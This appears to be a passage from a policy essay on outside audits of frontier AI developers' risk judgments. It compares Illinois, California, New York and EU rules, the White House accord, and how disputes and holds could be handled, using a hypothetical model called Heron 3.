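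The third method grades processes on a five-level maturity scale. For example, a company that promises to forecast when its models will reach a threshold is at the first level if it makes few forecasts or none. It is at the third level, usually the target, if it forecasts consistently and uses the results in its decisions. It is at the fifth if its accuracy consistently matches that of the best forecasters.

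Heron 3's developer would do well in a review based on controls. Its assessors gave their estimates before discussing them, the laboratory finished the trial, and a named person signed the decision. A control requiring precautions above a 5% chance would be more demanding, but the reviewer would then have to decide whose estimate counts, which again means assessing the judgment itself. The maturity scale comes closest to a standard, because its target level sets a minimum quality for the process. But a company with a mature process can still misjudge a model. A compliance reviewer therefore needs to state separately how much to defer when a promise depends on expert judgment.

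### What the laws ask reviewers to judge

Several laws now provide for outside checks, or soon will:

| Law | Who does the checking | What they judge |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | A private auditor, every year from 2028 | Compliance, and the company's internal controls |
| California SB 53 | The state attorney general | Compliance |
| New York's RAISE Act | State officials | Compliance |
| California SB 813 | Organisations the state will designate | Risk, and perhaps compliance |
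| California AB 1405 | The state, through a register of auditors | How the auditors behave |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Compliance and risk |

None of them tells the reviewer how much weight to give the developer's own judgment.

The Illinois law comes closest to setting up a review of risk judgments. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) describes it as closely modelled on the California and New York acts. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that those two acts mainly require developers to assess risks themselves and disclose how they do it. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither act requires an annual outside audit.

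The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire a third party for an "independent audit of compliance". The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied", describes any "material deviations" and the reasons for them, and assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible have real power. The auditor may see unredacted documents, though the company can require the auditor to read them on its premises without taking notes. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.

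"Substantially" allows for small lapses, such as a report that is two days late, but it doesn't help with a disputed judgment. A developer must comply with its own framework, among other things, and Heron 3's developer had promised precautions above a 5% chance. One auditor might reason that the developer complied because the committee considered the question, concluded that the chance was lower, and acted accordingly. Another might conclude that the chance was 6% and report a material deviation. The text of the law supports either approach.

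The auditor may also have to judge reasonableness because the section being audited forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was made "in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Heron 3's developer had announced that its tests "showed" no serious help with biological weapons, which overstated an inconclusive trial. An auditor who applies the whole section would have to decide whether that claim was misleading and, if so, whether it was reasonable. This test applies only to statements, however, so it would not catch a careless decision by a developer that said nothing misleading.

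The law doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the framework is good enough. A developer must describe how it sets thresholds and reviews the "adequacy of mitigations", but it chooses the thresholds itself. If Heron 3's developer had promised precautions only above 40%, it could pass the audit easily.

California's newer laws, signed in September 2026, leave most of this to officials. According to the summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must act by January 2028 on choosing and regulating "independent verification organizations", which need demonstrated expertise in "assessing the risks" of AI systems. Sources describe these organisations' job differently. The sponsor's press release, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, mentions potential safety risks, while CIO Dive reports that the organisations will assess compliance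 with state law. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version may explain the difference, since it defined a covered audit as either a check of compliance with state law or an assessment under an "advanced safety standard".

An early version of SB 813 would also have required courts to give some deference to the reviewer's certification. If a certified AI system injured someone, the judge would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. The final summary does not include this presumption. Leaving it out seems wise while nobody knows how good the certifiers will be, because a certifier's mistake would have made it harder for victims to win compensation.

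AB 1405 regulates the auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may conduct the audits it covers, and each report must include a signed statement that the auditor followed the act. The state can remove an auditor who breaks the rules. An auditor can't seek a job with the company during the audit, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), but the legislature dropped an earlier ban on taking one in the 12 months afterwards.

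The EU's rules give a public authority the strongest role. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models. Article 92 lets the Commission, or independent experts it appoints, evaluate a model to check compliance when the developer's information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can request access to the model, including its source code. Charnock and colleagues note that the EU Code of Practice also requires signatories to have qualified outside evaluators test their models.

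If an evaluation gives rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission request measures to reduce it. That phrase sets how much the Commission must find before intervening, but it doesn't settle whether the Commission should start from the developer's estimate or make its own. Since evaluations exist to investigate risk directly, a fresh assessment seems the more natural reading.

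### The White House accord

The accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026 is voluntary. Desai explains that it calls for outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether developers' internal controls work. Assessing adequacy is more demanding than checking that the controls exist, but a control can work perfectly and still enforce a bad threshold. The company's own staff are supposed to deal with the risks an assessment identifies, and an independent board committee oversees their response. If a developer disputes a finding, Desai expects the evaluator to stand by the evidence and the developer to decide whether to run more tests, fix the problem or restrict the release.

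By early November the accord still did not define a qualified independent assessor, but accountants had started to offer their own form of assessment. The American accountants' professional body and a firm called AIUC were combining SOC 2, a standard examination of a company's security and related controls, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

### After an adverse finding

The right response depends on what the reviewer found wrong. If Heron 3's committee had a good reason to give the specialists' failed attempt more weight than the trial but didn't write it down, it can supply the reason, as an agency does when a court sends a decision back. If the specialists had only two days with the model, a written explanation won't help, and the developer should arrange a longer attempt.

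Whether a finding should delay a company's actions is more contentious. Homewood and colleagues set out three options for a company that a reviewer finds noncompliant: carry on as before, delay certain actions until it complies in key areas, or delay them until it complies everywhere. They suggest naming the key areas and the actions in advance, and even their most comprehensive package goes no further than the second option. They also envisage the company choosing which findings it agrees with. A company with that choice would never have to delay a release because of a finding it disliked.

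A short hold can make sense even when the reviewer is probably wrong. If only one in ten adverse findings about a threshold is right, there is still a 10% chance of danger, about twice the 4.8% limit. This argument applies to findings that a model may have crossed a threshold, so a missing signature wouldn't justify a hold. Because holds give reviewers a lot of power, a hold should expire after perhaps ten working days unless the reviewer explains in writing why it should continue. For a model already on sale, such as Heron 3, the developer could switch on stronger filters during the hold instead of withdrawing the model.

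Charnock and colleagues describe how a dispute could then be escalated. A senior employee responsible for safety would review the findings and oversee the company's response. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. As the practice matures, particularly serious concerns would go to a government body if everyone else had failed to deal with them.

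They also want the disagreement to be public. Embedded evaluators would report at least quarterly, list any recommendations the developer had not yet addressed, and say whether redactions were material to their conclusions. The developer would publish which recommendations it planned to adopt and how. In Illinois, the company must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report, with a summary, within 30 days of receiving it. Publicity may make staff more guarded, but without it a developer could reject a finding without giving outsiders a reason.

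### Who decides if they still disagree

In America, the developer decides what follows from an audit finding. Under the Illinois law, neither the auditor nor the attorney general can stop a release. The attorney general can only sue for a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer that skipped its first audit would therefore risk a maximum fine of roughly what Brundage and colleagues think an AAL-2 audit costs. If the attorney general sued a developer for breaking its framework, a judge would have to decide whether the developer had complied and how far to defer to its experts, which the legislature left open.

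The Commission can go much further, requiring a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model and fining it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge this in the EU's courts. But when a decision rests on a complex technical assessment, those courts traditionally look for a manifest error rather than redo the analysis. If they follow that practice here, they will defer more to the Commission than to the developer, who will have to show that the Commission was clearly wrong.

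Where no regulator has that power, the developer and the reviewer should agree on a tie-breaker before the review starts. Heron 3's board committee would be a poor choice because it voted for the release and would be judging its own decision. A more independent body, like Anthropic's Trust, would be better if it could keep the precautions in place until it gave its reasons.
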